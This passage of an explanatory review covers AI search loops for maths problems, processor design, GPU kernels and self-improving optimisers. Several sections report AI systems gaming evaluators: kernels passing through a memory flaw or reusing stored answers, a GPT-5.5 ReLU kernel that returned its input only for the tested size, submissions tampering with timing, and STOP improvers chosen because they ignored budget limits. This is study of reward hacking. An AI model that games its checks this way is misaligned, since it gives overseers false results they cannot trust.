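The results support calling the baselines "competitive", as the paper's title does, but do not show that they are better. If the methods were equal, six wins out of ten could easily happen by chance. ShinkaEvolve was also run only once on each mathematical problem. Independent sampling did clearly worse than AIDE on Kaggle, where programs often fail because of small details in the data. Both baselines needed an extra step there to repair programs that crashed.

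There is little reason to suspect a bias against ShinkaEvolve. Risi works at Sakana AI, the company that developed it, and Gideoni did part of the work during an internship there. They also adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because it was not competitive when run with the defaults.

A $20 search did not always match AlphaEvolve, which probably had a much larger budget. One problem is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record, while both baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. But conditioned sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of the nine problems.

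### Better problem descriptions

Changing the search space helped more than changing the search method. One of the nine problems is to lower a bound concerning a function and its Fourier transform. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all the methods in the test matched it. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed more polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. Both baselines and ShinkaEvolve then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

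Human experts designed both formulations. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that current systems are less open-ended than their creators suggest, because the systems do not change the parts of the problem that matter most. They point out that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, also found that a good formulation or a hint about a theorem could determine whether a search succeeded.

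Hints in the prompt can make one method look better than another. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square includes hints such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve found its best published packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same hints made both baselines worse, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's developers had written them to correct its particular mistakes. Comparing methods using the same expert prompt is therefore not always fair.

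### Noisy scores for agent scaffolds

Gideoni and colleagues also searched for scaffolds that help a small language model answer questions from AIME, a school mathematics competition. Each scaffold answered 30 questions three times, and each search chose the scaffold with the best score. On the following year's questions, the chosen scaffolds lost more than 10 per cent in accuracy. A simple majority vote, which takes the model's most common answer from five or ten attempts at each question, lost only about 5 per cent and did better on the new questions than every chosen scaffold.

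Part of the drop came from selecting scaffolds that had scored well by luck. The winning scaffolds were less accurate on the original questions when the researchers tested them ten times instead of three. The apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling also disappeared.

The proposed remedy is to retest only the most promising scaffolds on more questions, much like confirming a result on new seeds. Retesting the best fifth takes about half as much evaluation as testing every scaffold thoroughly. With this method, independent sampling found a better scaffold, which did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

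### Evidence in favour of evolution

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with its evolutionary part switched off, so that the language model received the same starting program every time. Averaged over three runs, results were clearly worse on both tasks, matrix multiplication and the sphere problem. This shows that building on earlier programs can help, but not that a complex database is necessary, because conditioned sampling also builds on earlier programs.

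*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes its system as sample-efficient, meaning that it needs to test few programs. Gideoni and colleagues report that its circle-packing search took only 150 programs and about $12, while in an earlier version of their study, independent sampling found the same packing with 1,000 programs and a better prompt. This suggests that ShinkaEvolve has an advantage on that problem, although the two methods had different prompts. Across all nine mathematical problems, counting programs instead of dollars made the baselines look only slightly worse.

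The details of the evolutionary method may also matter. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open-source system with islands and reports that the system beat both ShinkaEvolve and the similar OpenEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. The comparison did not include plain sampling, so it does not show whether evolution was needed.

Sample efficiency is especially important in architecture search. A mathematical program may need only five minutes on an ordinary processor, while each small model in ASI-Arch's first stage took more than five GPU hours on average. A more complicated search would therefore be worthwhile even if it only modestly reduced the number of candidates. Gideoni and colleagues did not test search for language-model architectures, so their results do not show whether evolution would provide that reduction.

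## An agent loop that redesigns a processor

Engineers describe a processor's circuits in code, so a coding agent can edit a processor much as it edits a training script. In April 2026, the developer F. S. Bonetto released auto-arch-tournament, which applies autoresearch's method to a small processor core. In just under ten hours, the loop raised the core's estimated speed by 92 per cent and overtook a well-known open-source design. The evaluator checks correctness unusually strictly, partly by mathematical proof. Its measure of speed is weaker because it combines a simulation with an estimate, without testing a physical chip.

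### The core and its score

The core follows RISC-V, an open standard that defines the instructions a processor must carry out but leaves the circuits to the designer. Its five-stage pipeline fetches an instruction, decodes it, calculates, accesses memory and stores the result. The stages work on five instructions at once, so ideally the core finishes one per clock cycle. It is slower when an instruction has to wait for an earlier result, or when the program jumps elsewhere and the core must discard instructions it has already fetched. AI Beat (2026) compares the starting version to a core from a graduate course, with no caches and no jump prediction.

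The target is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that users can reconfigure after manufacture. Its logic consists mainly of lookup tables, tiny memories that store a logical function's output for every combination of a few inputs. Layout software assigns each part of a design to specific lookup tables and decides how to connect them. The number of tables a design needs is a simple measure of its size.

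All the stages advance together on each tick of a clock. The time between ticks must be long enough for signals to pass through the slowest chain of logic in the core. If that chain takes 5 nanoseconds, the clock cannot run faster than 200 million ticks per second, or 200 MHz. Splitting the chain over two cycles allows a faster clock, but some instructions may then need an extra cycle.

The score is the number of times per second that the core could run CoreMark, a small standard benchmark that works through lists, matrices and short strings of text. The evaluator calculates it as

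$$\text{score} = f \times c$$

where *f* is the clock frequency in MHz and *c* is the number of CoreMark iterations per million clock cycles, usually written CoreMark/MHz. The starting core had a frequency of 135 MHz and 2.23 CoreMark/MHz, which gives 301 iterations per second.

### One proposal through the evaluator

The loop tests three proposals at a time. For each one, an agent writes a short hypothesis, and a second agent edits the core's code in its own copy of the repository. The original core divided numbers in a single cycle, inside the unit that also handles addition. One successful proposal moved division to a separate unit. Each division then takes several cycles, but simpler instructions no longer share their unit with a long chain of logic.

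The evaluator first runs 53 formal checks. Each check expresses a rule as a logical formula, and a solver either proves that no input breaks the rule or produces one that does. For the new division unit, a useful rule is that no later instruction reads the result before it is ready. An agent could easily break this rule when it turns a one-cycle operation into a longer one. Simulation can test only one set of inputs at a time, and the number of possible sets doubles with every input bit, as RISC-V International explains. Two 32-bit numbers have 2<sup>64</sup> possible combinations, about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second.

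The checks do not depend on the pipeline's internal design. Whenever the core finishes an instruction, it outputs the instruction, its inputs and its result through a standard set of signals called RVFI. M-Labs' *riscv-formal-nmigen*, a version of the open-source framework behind this interface, keeps its definitions of individual instructions separate from its checks on the whole core. An agent can therefore rearrange the pipeline without anyone rewriting the checks. But these proofs often cover only a limited number of cycles after the core starts, so they can miss a fault that takes longer to appear.

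Co-simulation complements the proofs, which cover every input but only for a short time. The candidate and a trusted reference model run the same programs, and the evaluator compares their results. This covers only a few inputs, but over longer runs.

Next, the layout software nextpnr places the design on the FPGA three times, with different random seeds. The evaluator takes the median of the three estimated frequencies so that one lucky layout doesn't inflate the result. Because it measures after placement, it gives no credit for savings that the design tools would have made anyway, as they did with AlphaEvolve's TPU circuit.

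Finally, the evaluator runs CoreMark in simulation and checks its output, so a core cannot gain speed by producing wrong answers. The division proposal passed every step and became part of the champion. It also roughly halved the number of lookup tables, a reduction the agent had not predicted.

### Ten changes out of 73

The loop tested 73 proposals in 9 hours and 51 minutes. It accepted 10 and rejected 50 as slower. Another 9 were incorrect, and 4 did not fit on the FPGA. A loop that measured only speed might have kept some of the incorrect designs, because a core can become faster by skipping a step that it needs.

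Besides the division unit, the accepted changes included ways to predict which instruction the program will run next. One assumes that the program will take any backward branch, because such branches usually close a loop. Another makes the core start fetching from the target of a direct jump as soon as it fetches the jump instruction. A separate change lets the core hold one pending write to memory. These are established techniques, as were most of autoresearch's changes to nanochat, and the agents' contribution was to choose those that suited this core and make them work. Bonetto found that early proposals tended to converge on similar ideas, much as He and colleagues observed in longer loops.

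### Splitting the 92 per cent

The final core has 2.91 CoreMark/MHz and an estimated frequency of 199 MHz, for a score of 577. Its gain over the starting core is the product of two factors:

$$\frac{577}{301}\approx\frac{2.91}{2.23}\times\frac{199}{135}\approx 1.30\times1.47\approx 1.92$$

The 1.30 factor is more reliable than the 1.47 factor because a simulation of the same core running the same program always takes the same number of cycles. That part of the gain cannot be due to chance, though it may be specific to CoreMark. The 1.47 factor comes from an estimate that varies with the seed, and it accounts for about 59 per cent of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, where the factors add up.

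Some of the ten changes probably passed partly by chance. If the 60 candidates that received a score had differed only by noise, the loop would still have kept about 3.7 of them. An engineer who had worked on RISC-V cores for the same make of FPGA thought nearly all the frequency gains looked like layout noise, except those from the division unit and one of the predictors. But noise is unlikely to explain most of a 47 per cent rise. The starting core in Bonetto's related benchmark, HWE Bench, also has 2.23 CoreMark/MHz but an estimated frequency of 127 MHz. If it is the same core, the frequency estimate differed by only about 6 per cent between the two projects.

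### Would the core run at 199 MHz?

A bigger worry is that nextpnr may overestimate the clock speeds of fast designs. The same engineer reported that, on a related board more than a year earlier, no design that nextpnr rated above about 175 MHz had worked. The table shows how the result would change under different clock-speed limits. It compares the core with VexRiscv, a human-designed, open-source RISC-V core that scores 370 at an estimated 144 MHz on the same FPGA.

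| Clock frequency of the final core | Iterations per second | Gain over starting core | Lead over VexRiscv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 MHz (estimated) | 577 | 92% | 56% |
| 175 MHz (reported limit) | 509 | 69% | 38% |
| 135 MHz (same as starting core) | 393 | 30% | 6% |

The final core would stay ahead of VexRiscv at any frequency above 127 MHz. The 175 MHz limit is one person's experience, and nextpnr may have improved since. If the software overrates every design by the same proportion, the percentage gain is unaffected. But a search loop tends to keep the designs that its evaluator overrates most. An error that matters little for an ordinary project can therefore grow over 73 proposals.

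Running the core on a board would settle the question, but Bonetto was still waiting for one after publishing the results. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes the project's standard evaluation in October as the result of a CoreMark simulation multiplied by the estimated frequency, with no step that programs or runs a physical board.

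Some of the frequency gain may come from speeding up test logic that a manufacturer would leave out of a finished product. Among the accepted changes, AI Beat lists a "segmented" performance counter in RVFI, the interface that reports finished instructions to the formal checks. A wide counter can slow the clock because a carry may have to pass through all of its bits, and splitting it into segments shortens that path. Timing the first and last versions without RVFI would show how much of the gain depends on it.

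### How fair is the comparison with VexRiscv?

VexRiscv's score works out to 2.57 CoreMark/MHz. Itoh and Kadomoto quote the same figure for its "full max perf" configuration, so Bonetto did not pick a weak version. They also report that it runs at 200 MHz on a different FPGA. VexRiscv's developers wrote it for many chips, while the agents spent ten hours adapting their core to one chip and one benchmark.

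The engineer who doubted the frequency estimates also argued that the changes mostly work around this FPGA's slow adders and connections. Bonetto accepted the criticism of the chip but replied that the 13 per cent lead in CoreMark/MHz does not depend on it. That lead is a better guide to the architecture's quality than the 56 per cent lead in total speed. Letting the same loop tune VexRiscv for the same FPGA would show how much of the remaining speed lead comes from specialising for that chip.

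Baselines were also central to a dispute over Google's earlier work on chip layout. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learning agent could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, with results comparable to or better than those of human experts. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old search technique, generally did better. The Google team objected that the rebuilt agent had not trained on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. Google has used the method's layouts in several generations of its TPU, so they are good enough to manufacture, but this doesn't show that the agent would beat a well-tuned older method given the same design and computing budget.

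### One benchmark and many programs

Bonetto's loop scores designs only on CoreMark, and Bonetto has acknowledged that the core is largely overfitted to it. Embench, a set of 19 small programs for embedded processors, would be a natural held-out test, but it is not part of the standard evaluation. A speaker at FOSDEM (2025), an open-source conference, showed that the choice of benchmark matters when comparing versions of RISC-V with different optional instructions. Embench showed differences between the versions, but CoreMark gave the same result for the last four additions, so it could not show whether they were useful.

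Itoh and Kadomoto, of the University of Tokyo, tested their processor with Embench and on a real board. Under human supervision, their agents developed a very simple RISC-V core into one that can start three instructions per cycle and run them out of order. On the board, the final core reached 5.61 CoreMark/MHz at 130 MHz, or about 731 iterations per second. On 18 Embench programs, its average frequency-adjusted score was 1.76 times that of the Cortex-M4, a common embedded processor. The core needs over 30,000 lookup tables, so it is not directly comparable to Bonetto's. An earlier five-stage version reached 2.87 CoreMark/MHz on the board, which makes Bonetto's 2.91 plausible for a core of this type, though the two projects may have compiled CoreMark differently.

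The board also exposed a problem with short tests. The agents had added a better jump predictor, and the new core needed fewer cycles over 10 CoreMark iterations but 10 per cent more over 8,000. A worker agent traced the slowdown to iteration 238, when another predictor, which decides whether a read from memory must wait for earlier writes, got stuck on "wait". Waiting prevented the errors from which the predictor would have learned to stop waiting. The answers were still correct, so neither a proof of correctness nor a comparison of results would have caught the slowdown.

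A full-length simulation also showed the slowdown, but took over three hours longer than the FPGA board. For the final core, 8,000 iterations took 3.9 hours to simulate and 24.5 minutes to test on the board. Almost all of the 24.5 minutes was spent preparing the layout, while loading a finished layout and running the benchmark took 27.5 seconds. Bonetto's loop already prepares a layout for every candidate, so testing each one on a board would probably add little time.

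### A ranking of language models

*HWE Bench*, by Bonetto (posting as fesens), uses a similar loop to rank language models. Each model gets 15 rounds of three attempts to improve the same starting core, and most models completed two or three of these runs. The score comes from the same combination of simulation and estimated frequency, although Bonetto describes it as a core's actual speed on a real FPGA. (Cui et al. (2026) use the name HWE-Bench for an unrelated benchmark of 417 tasks drawn from existing hardware projects.)

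The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores and frequencies. "High" and "xhigh" are settings for how much reasoning a model does.

| Designer | Best score | Average score | Estimated MHz, best core | CoreMark/MHz | Best score with a 175 MHz limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 525 | 468 | 220 | 2.39 | 418 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 514 | 505 | 203 | 2.53 | 443 |
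| GPT-5.5, high | 462 | 430 | 187 | 2.47 | 432 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 432 | 424 | 201 | 2.15 | 376 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 396 | 340 | 166 | 2.39 | 396 |
| VexRiscv (human) | 370 | – | 144 | 2.57 | 370 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 355 | 339 | 150 | 2.36 | 355 |
| Starting core | 283 | – | 127 | 2.23 | 283 |

GPT-5.5 leads because the ranking uses each model's best run. It also had more chances at a high score, with three runs to GPT-5.4's two. GPT-5.4's average score is 37 points higher, but that difference is only about one standard error, so the runs do not show which model is the better designer. Kimi K2.6's average must leave out its best run, because the published spread of ±8 around 340 is far too narrow to include that run's score of 396.

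None of the language models' designs does as much work per cycle as VexRiscv. Five beat it only because their estimated frequencies are higher, and four of those estimates are above the 175 MHz at which the engineer's designs failed. If frequencies were capped at 175 MHz, all five would still beat VexRiscv, the weakest by less than 2 per cent, but GPT-5.4 would take first place and GPT-5.5 at medium would drop below Kimi. VexRiscv is also the smallest of these cores, with fewer than 4,000 lookup tables compared with 5,500 to 10,200 for the models' designs.

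### VerCore: a core from a 219-word specification

Bonetto's agents began with a working processor, but an agent that the start-up Verkor described in March 2026 began with 219 words of requirements. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that these asked for a five-stage RISC-V core with multiplication, a clock of about 1.6 GHz and the highest possible CoreMark score. After 12 hours the agent had produced VerCore, with a complete layout file of the kind that a chip factory uses. VerCore runs at 1.48 GHz and scores 3,261 on CoreMark.

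These figures come from software too. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*, nobody had manufactured VerCore, and its layout uses ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory offers. Much of the high score comes from the clock speed, since a dedicated chip can run far faster than an FPGA. VerCore scores 2.20 per MHz, about the same as the core Bonetto's loop started from, although the compiler and memory may differ.

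The agent checked its processor against Spike, a standard RISC-V simulator. In one early version, a jump failed to cancel the instruction after it, which then wrote to the wrong register. The agent found a mismatch with Spike at the third register write and traced it to the jump using a recording of the circuit's signals. To improve speed, the agent built complete layouts of versions that lose one or two cycles at a taken branch, and found that the one-cycle version could still meet the frequency target.

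Krishna and colleagues found that the agent depended heavily on measurable requirements. Their specification limited the core to an average of 1.5 cycles per instruction. When they omitted this limit, the agent sometimes produced a core that handled branches much less efficiently, even though the goal was still a high CoreMark score. The agent also once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter path through the circuit. This is untrue of hardware, and the agent corrected itself only after seeing the timing reports.

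Unlike Bonetto's evaluator, this process relied on testing rather than proof. In the follow-up, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), the agent ran 918,000 test cases on a unit that adds and subtracts 32-bit numbers. The cases were chosen partly at random and partly to include awkward values. Though thorough by ordinary standards, these tests covered only about one in 20 trillion of the possible pairs of inputs. They could miss an error confined to a few unusual pairs, and a manufacturer cannot repair a finished chip with a software update.

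Some engineers objected that the language models may have seen open-source RISC-V cores during training, an objection Krishna and colleagues call specious. It matters little to someone who needs a working core, but it bears on whether an agent can design something new. Their later project is better evidence on that question because they knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant, a method Google announced in March 2026 for compressing a language model's working memory. An updated agent designed a TurboQuant accelerator in 80 hours. A shortage of simulation servers limited the full-system test to a context of 64 tokens, so the design remains untested on long texts.

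VerCore's clock speed is also less remarkable given that a simpler core reached 1.5 GHz without any search. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with some help from Opus 4.6, to design a five-stage core without multiplication. The agent first designed it for an older manufacturing process at 100 MHz, then moved the code unchanged to ASAP7, where it reached 1.50 GHz on the first attempt. Hsu's four runs cost $9.80 in total at standard model prices, while Tom's Hardware reports that VerCore took many tens of billions of tokens. The cores are not equivalent, because multiplication makes a high frequency harder to reach, but VerCore's result should still be compared with this kind of baseline.

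## GPU kernels and faulty evaluators

A GPU kernel is a program that performs one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics chip. Few researchers write their own kernels. Most use PyTorch, a Python library whose operations call kernels that experts have already tuned. A custom kernel can still be faster, often through fusion, which means carrying out several operations in one pass so that the chip doesn't have to store each intermediate result and read it back.

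GPU kernels suit a search loop because an evaluator can check each kernel's output against the PyTorch code and time how fast it runs. But both checks are easy to get wrong, and some of the largest speed-ups that agents appeared to achieve in 2025 and 2026 came from faults in the evaluator.

### KernelBench

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, a set of 250 tasks. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel can fuse, and Level 3 has 50 whole networks. A language model receives the PyTorch code and the exact size of the inputs, and writes a faster replacement. The evaluator compares the two versions' outputs on five random inputs, then times both versions repeatedly. Testing five inputs is a much weaker check than the formal proofs in Bonetto's processor loop.

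The score counts the tasks on which a kernel is both correct and more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch:

$$\text{fast}_p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i>p\right)$$

The metric fast<sub>0</sub> is the share of kernels that are correct, and fast<sub>1</sub> is the share that are both correct and faster than PyTorch. A kernel that is 1 per cent faster adds as much to fast<sub>1</sub> as one that is 50 times faster.

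In February 2025, the best models given a single attempt beat PyTorch on fewer than 20 per cent of tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues let models revise their kernels using error messages and timings, the best fast<sub>1</sub> scores rose from 12 to 43 per cent on level 1, from 36 to 72 per cent on level 2, and from 12 to 18 per cent on level 3.

By late 2026, agents had largely solved the original benchmark. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* produced correct kernels for all 250 tasks. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists two systems, KernelSkill and STARK, that beat PyTorch on every Level 2 task. Large gains are less common. *KernelZero* (2026) describes a specially trained model that beat PyTorch on 87 per cent of Level 1 tasks within ten attempts but rarely doubled PyTorch's speed on Level 2.

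### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI, the company that later developed ShinkaEvolve, announced an agent system that wrote kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its chips. The company claimed that its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns PyTorch code into GPU kernels in four stages. First, a language model rewrites the code as a plain function. It then translates that function into a working kernel, using error messages to correct its mistakes. The third stage is an evolutionary search. In each round, the system gives several language models up to five earlier correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and they generate four new ones. In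 the last stage, the system uses kernels from related tasks as examples. Each finished kernel cost about $15 and took less than two hours to produce.

Typical speed-ups were far smaller than those announced. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. The claimed speed-ups of 50 times or more came from a few operations.

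Outsiders who tested the published kernels could not reproduce the claimed speed-ups. A Twitter user, @main_horse, helped identify a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company had already discarded some early results over a related problem, in which the system reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. A kernel that computes nothing can appear to have produced the correct answer if that answer is still in memory.

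Lange and colleagues wrote that the flaw affected "a small percentage of cases". The company changed this to "a number of cases" in a statement quoted by Halfacree, which also said that the system could exploit other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks and apologised. According to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia story, chief executive David Ha expected the corrected gains to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1 to 2 times. The median speed-up in the company's own report falls within that range, so it was plausible from the start, unlike the report's extreme figures.

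### Real speed-ups on badly chosen tasks

The most prominent gain, a 57-fold speedup in multiplying by a diagonal matrix, came from skipping unnecessary arithmetic, not from a memory flaw. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere except along its main diagonal, so multiplying by it only rescales each row of the other matrix. For two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, that takes a million multiplications. The benchmark's PyTorch code did a full matrix multiplication, which takes a billion. The kernel's answer was correct and the speedup was real, but any programmer who noticed the zeros could have made the same change in PyTorch.

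A follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), describes a kernel that appeared to be 124 times faster because its task was faulty. One step of the task was softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Each list had only one number, so the share was always 1 and the preceding calculations made no difference to the output. The kernel skipped those calculations and used the constant.

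### How repairs change the reported speed-up

Lange and colleagues ran an improved version of their system on the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2 and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times when they excluded flawed tasks, such as those with inefficient PyTorch code or nearly constant outputs. Their filter removed 88 tasks, mostly because a language model had classified the PyTorch code as inefficient. Some of the excluded speed-ups may have been useful, so the drop is not necessarily all due to cheating.

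They also built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting states, times it in more than one way, and covers the backward pass, the calculation used in training to adjust a network's weights. Its tasks come from practical networks, including a Llama language model. The system still achieved speed-ups of up to 2.5 times in the forward pass, with smaller gains in the backward pass. The kernels for two simple operations lost speed on input sizes the search had not used, but the kernel for part of an image classifier kept its advantage.

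*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later measured the effects of two other repairs separately. It gave seven language models five attempts at each KernelBench task and kept the fastest correct kernel. The first repair was a fairer baseline. Recent NVIDIA chips have special circuits for matrix multiplication. PyTorch can use them through a setting called TF32, which slightly reduces precision. The original benchmark left this setting off, so a kernel could look much faster just by turning it on.

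Zhang and colleagues' second repair was to add hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative numbers. KernelBench had drawn all its test inputs from between 0 and 1, but ReLU, a common function in neural networks, changes only negative numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged, and it passed the original test and appeared to be 374 times faster.

| Repair | Kernels tested | Speed-up before | Speed-up after |
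|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude flawed tasks | Sakana AI's system, Levels 1 and 2 | 3.13× | 1.49× |
| Vary the inputs | GPT-5.5, Level 1 | 1.37× | 1.17× |
| Then turn on TF32 in PyTorch | GPT-5.5, Level 1 | 1.17× | 0.90× |
| Turn on TF32 in PyTorch | GPT-5.5, Level 2 | 1.67× | 0.88× |
| Then vary the inputs | GPT-5.5, Level 2 | 0.88× | 0.85× |
| Both | GPT-5.5, all levels | 1.43× | 0.88× |

With both repairs, GPT-5.5's kernels were slower than PyTorch on average, though they were faster on 53 per cent of tasks. None of the other six models did better. The baseline mattered most on Level 2, where matrix multiplication takes up much of the time. The hidden inputs mattered more on Level 1, where a shortcut is easier to find.

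The choice of average also affects how much a false result distorts the reported speed-up. Zhang and colleagues used the geometric mean, which a single false speed-up of 374 times among 100 tasks raises by about 6 per cent. The same false result would add 3.7 to an ordinary average.

The figure of 0.88 depends on the test conditions. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a number format for which PyTorch uses the special circuits by default, GPT-5.5's Level 2 kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch. The models also had no chance to revise their kernels after seeing errors or timings, as they would in a search loop. However, the baseline was fairly easy to beat because it did not use PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically. *FastKernels* (2026) uses a harder baseline by comparing new kernels with those already in use in leading software for running language models.

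Timing faults are harder to express as a single correction. The main program can continue while the GPU is still working, so a badly placed timer may stop too early. Lange and colleagues point out that with very small kernels, most of the measured time may be CPU overhead.

### Why a search loop finds the faults

A candidate's score is its true quality plus any error in the evaluator. The keep rule sees only the sum, so it favours large errors in the candidate's favour just as it favours real improvements. More trials make such an error easier to find. If each proposal independently has a probability *q* of triggering a flaw, the chance that at least one of *n* proposals does so is

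$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If *q* is one in a thousand, the chance is about 1 per cent after 10 proposals and 63 per cent after 1,000. Sakana AI's archive holds 30,615 kernels for 250 tasks, or about 122 per task. That many proposals would give a chance of about 11 per cent on each task.

Once a search loop has found a flaw in its evaluator, it tends to build on that flaw. A kernel with a false speed-up of 50 times outscores any correctly measured candidate and becomes the best result so far. The CUDA Engineer could also give such a kernel to its language models as the last and fastest in their list of examples. Rerunning the kernel on the same evaluator would only reproduce the false score.

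A model can exploit a flaw in an evaluator without intending to cheat, since a program that made random edits could also find one by chance. In some cases, though, chance is an unlikely explanation. For example, GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel used its shortcut only for inputs of the size used in the test and calculated the correct answer for other sizes.

*SpecBench* (2026) avoids judging intent by using two scores, one visible to the agent and one hidden. A change counts as reward hacking, the usual term for exploiting a faulty measure, if it improves the visible score but not the hidden one. This definition also covers ordinary overfitting to the visible tests.

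### How often agents exploit the evaluator

The checks in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a kernel benchmark for NVIDIA's B200 chip, rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5 per cent, for exploiting the evaluator. The most common problem, in 6.4 per cent of submissions, was calculating with less precision than the task required. Most of the other rejected submissions interfered with the timing or reused earlier answers.

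The true rate could be higher, because the count includes only exploits that the checks caught. The submissions also may not be independent, since an agent that finds a flaw can reuse it in later versions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that such rates depend on the task and scaffold and should not be combined into one figure. The 14.5 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that the problem is common in kernel search, but not an estimate for coding agents in general.

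### Kernels that held up

Repairing the evaluators seems to remove most of the false gains. After making both of their repairs, Zhang and colleagues had two language models examine the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. The models agreed on six suspected exploits, and a manual review confirmed four. Both models may have missed others. Hidden tests that never change can also become less useful over time, because an agent that learns which ones it failed could adjust its kernel to pass them without correcting the underlying fault.

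Agent-written kernels have also done well where their developers did not control the scoring. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that their team won first place in the fully automated category for Gated DeltaNet kernels, in a competition with 245 submissions. No human wrote or edited any of its kernel code. AlphaEvolve's kernel for training Gemini had already gone into production at Google.

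SOL-ExecBench makes inflated results easier to spot because it compares each kernel with the chip's theoretical top speed. A kernel that appears to exceed that limit cannot have done all the work. *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) describes an agent system that led three of the benchmark's public leaderboards on 11 November 2026. The benchmark's site verified a correct kernel from the system for each of the 235 problems. On the 209 problems with public rankings, the kernels were 4.4 times as fast as the reference code. The rankings are more informative than this figure because they compare the kernels with other optimised ones.

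Dumoulin's system keeps every correct kernel in an archive, and a language model chooses which one to develop next or opts for a new design. The system uses checks outside the model to determine whether a kernel is correct. With more than a thousand agents running at once, the rate of reliable measurement limited further progress. One fix to how the system restarted evaluations let it run 3.6 times as many in the same time.

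## Loops that rewrite their own search procedure

People designed the search procedures of the loops described so far, and those procedures changed little as the loops ran. Since 2023, several systems have also let a loop edit its own search procedure. If a better procedure finds further improvements faster, including improvements to itself, progress could speed up. A rising best score is not enough to show such a speed-up, because the best score also rises in a loop whose search procedure never changes.

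In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine. *Goedel Machines* describes it as a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites. The program makes a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected score. Practical coding agents can't produce such proofs, so the systems below test each change instead.

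### STOP: an improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program that they call an improver. It takes a solution to some task and a function that scores solutions, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself. To do so it needs a score for improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues define as

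$$\hat u(I)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D}u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

Here *D* is a set of tasks, each with a scoring function *u* and a starting solution *s*, and *L* is the language model. The formula gives the average score of the solutions that improver *I* produces. In each round, the current improver uses *L* to generate new versions of its own code, tests them on the tasks and returns the best, which becomes the improver for the next round.

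The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string's label indicates whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. A solution must predict the labels of new strings. Across five runs with GPT-4, average accuracy on fresh puzzles started at about 61 per cent and rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average accuracy fell, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by 3 per cent or more. A bad edit to the improver does more damage than a bad edit in an ordinary loop, because the damaged improver writes the next version.

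GPT-4 mostly proposed textbook search methods, such as beam search, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the better improvers on five new tasks without further changes, and it beat the original improver on all five. The score rose from 21 to 75 per cent on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent on an assignment problem.

Some of these gains may come from using more of the allowed budget. On the original puzzle, a simple rule that kept requesting improvements until its budget ran out scored 64.2 per cent without any self-improvement. The comparison on the new tasks did not include this rule. The budget also needs strict enforcement, because when the limits were loose, programs that ignored them scored better and the improver selected them.

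### The Darwin Gödel Machine

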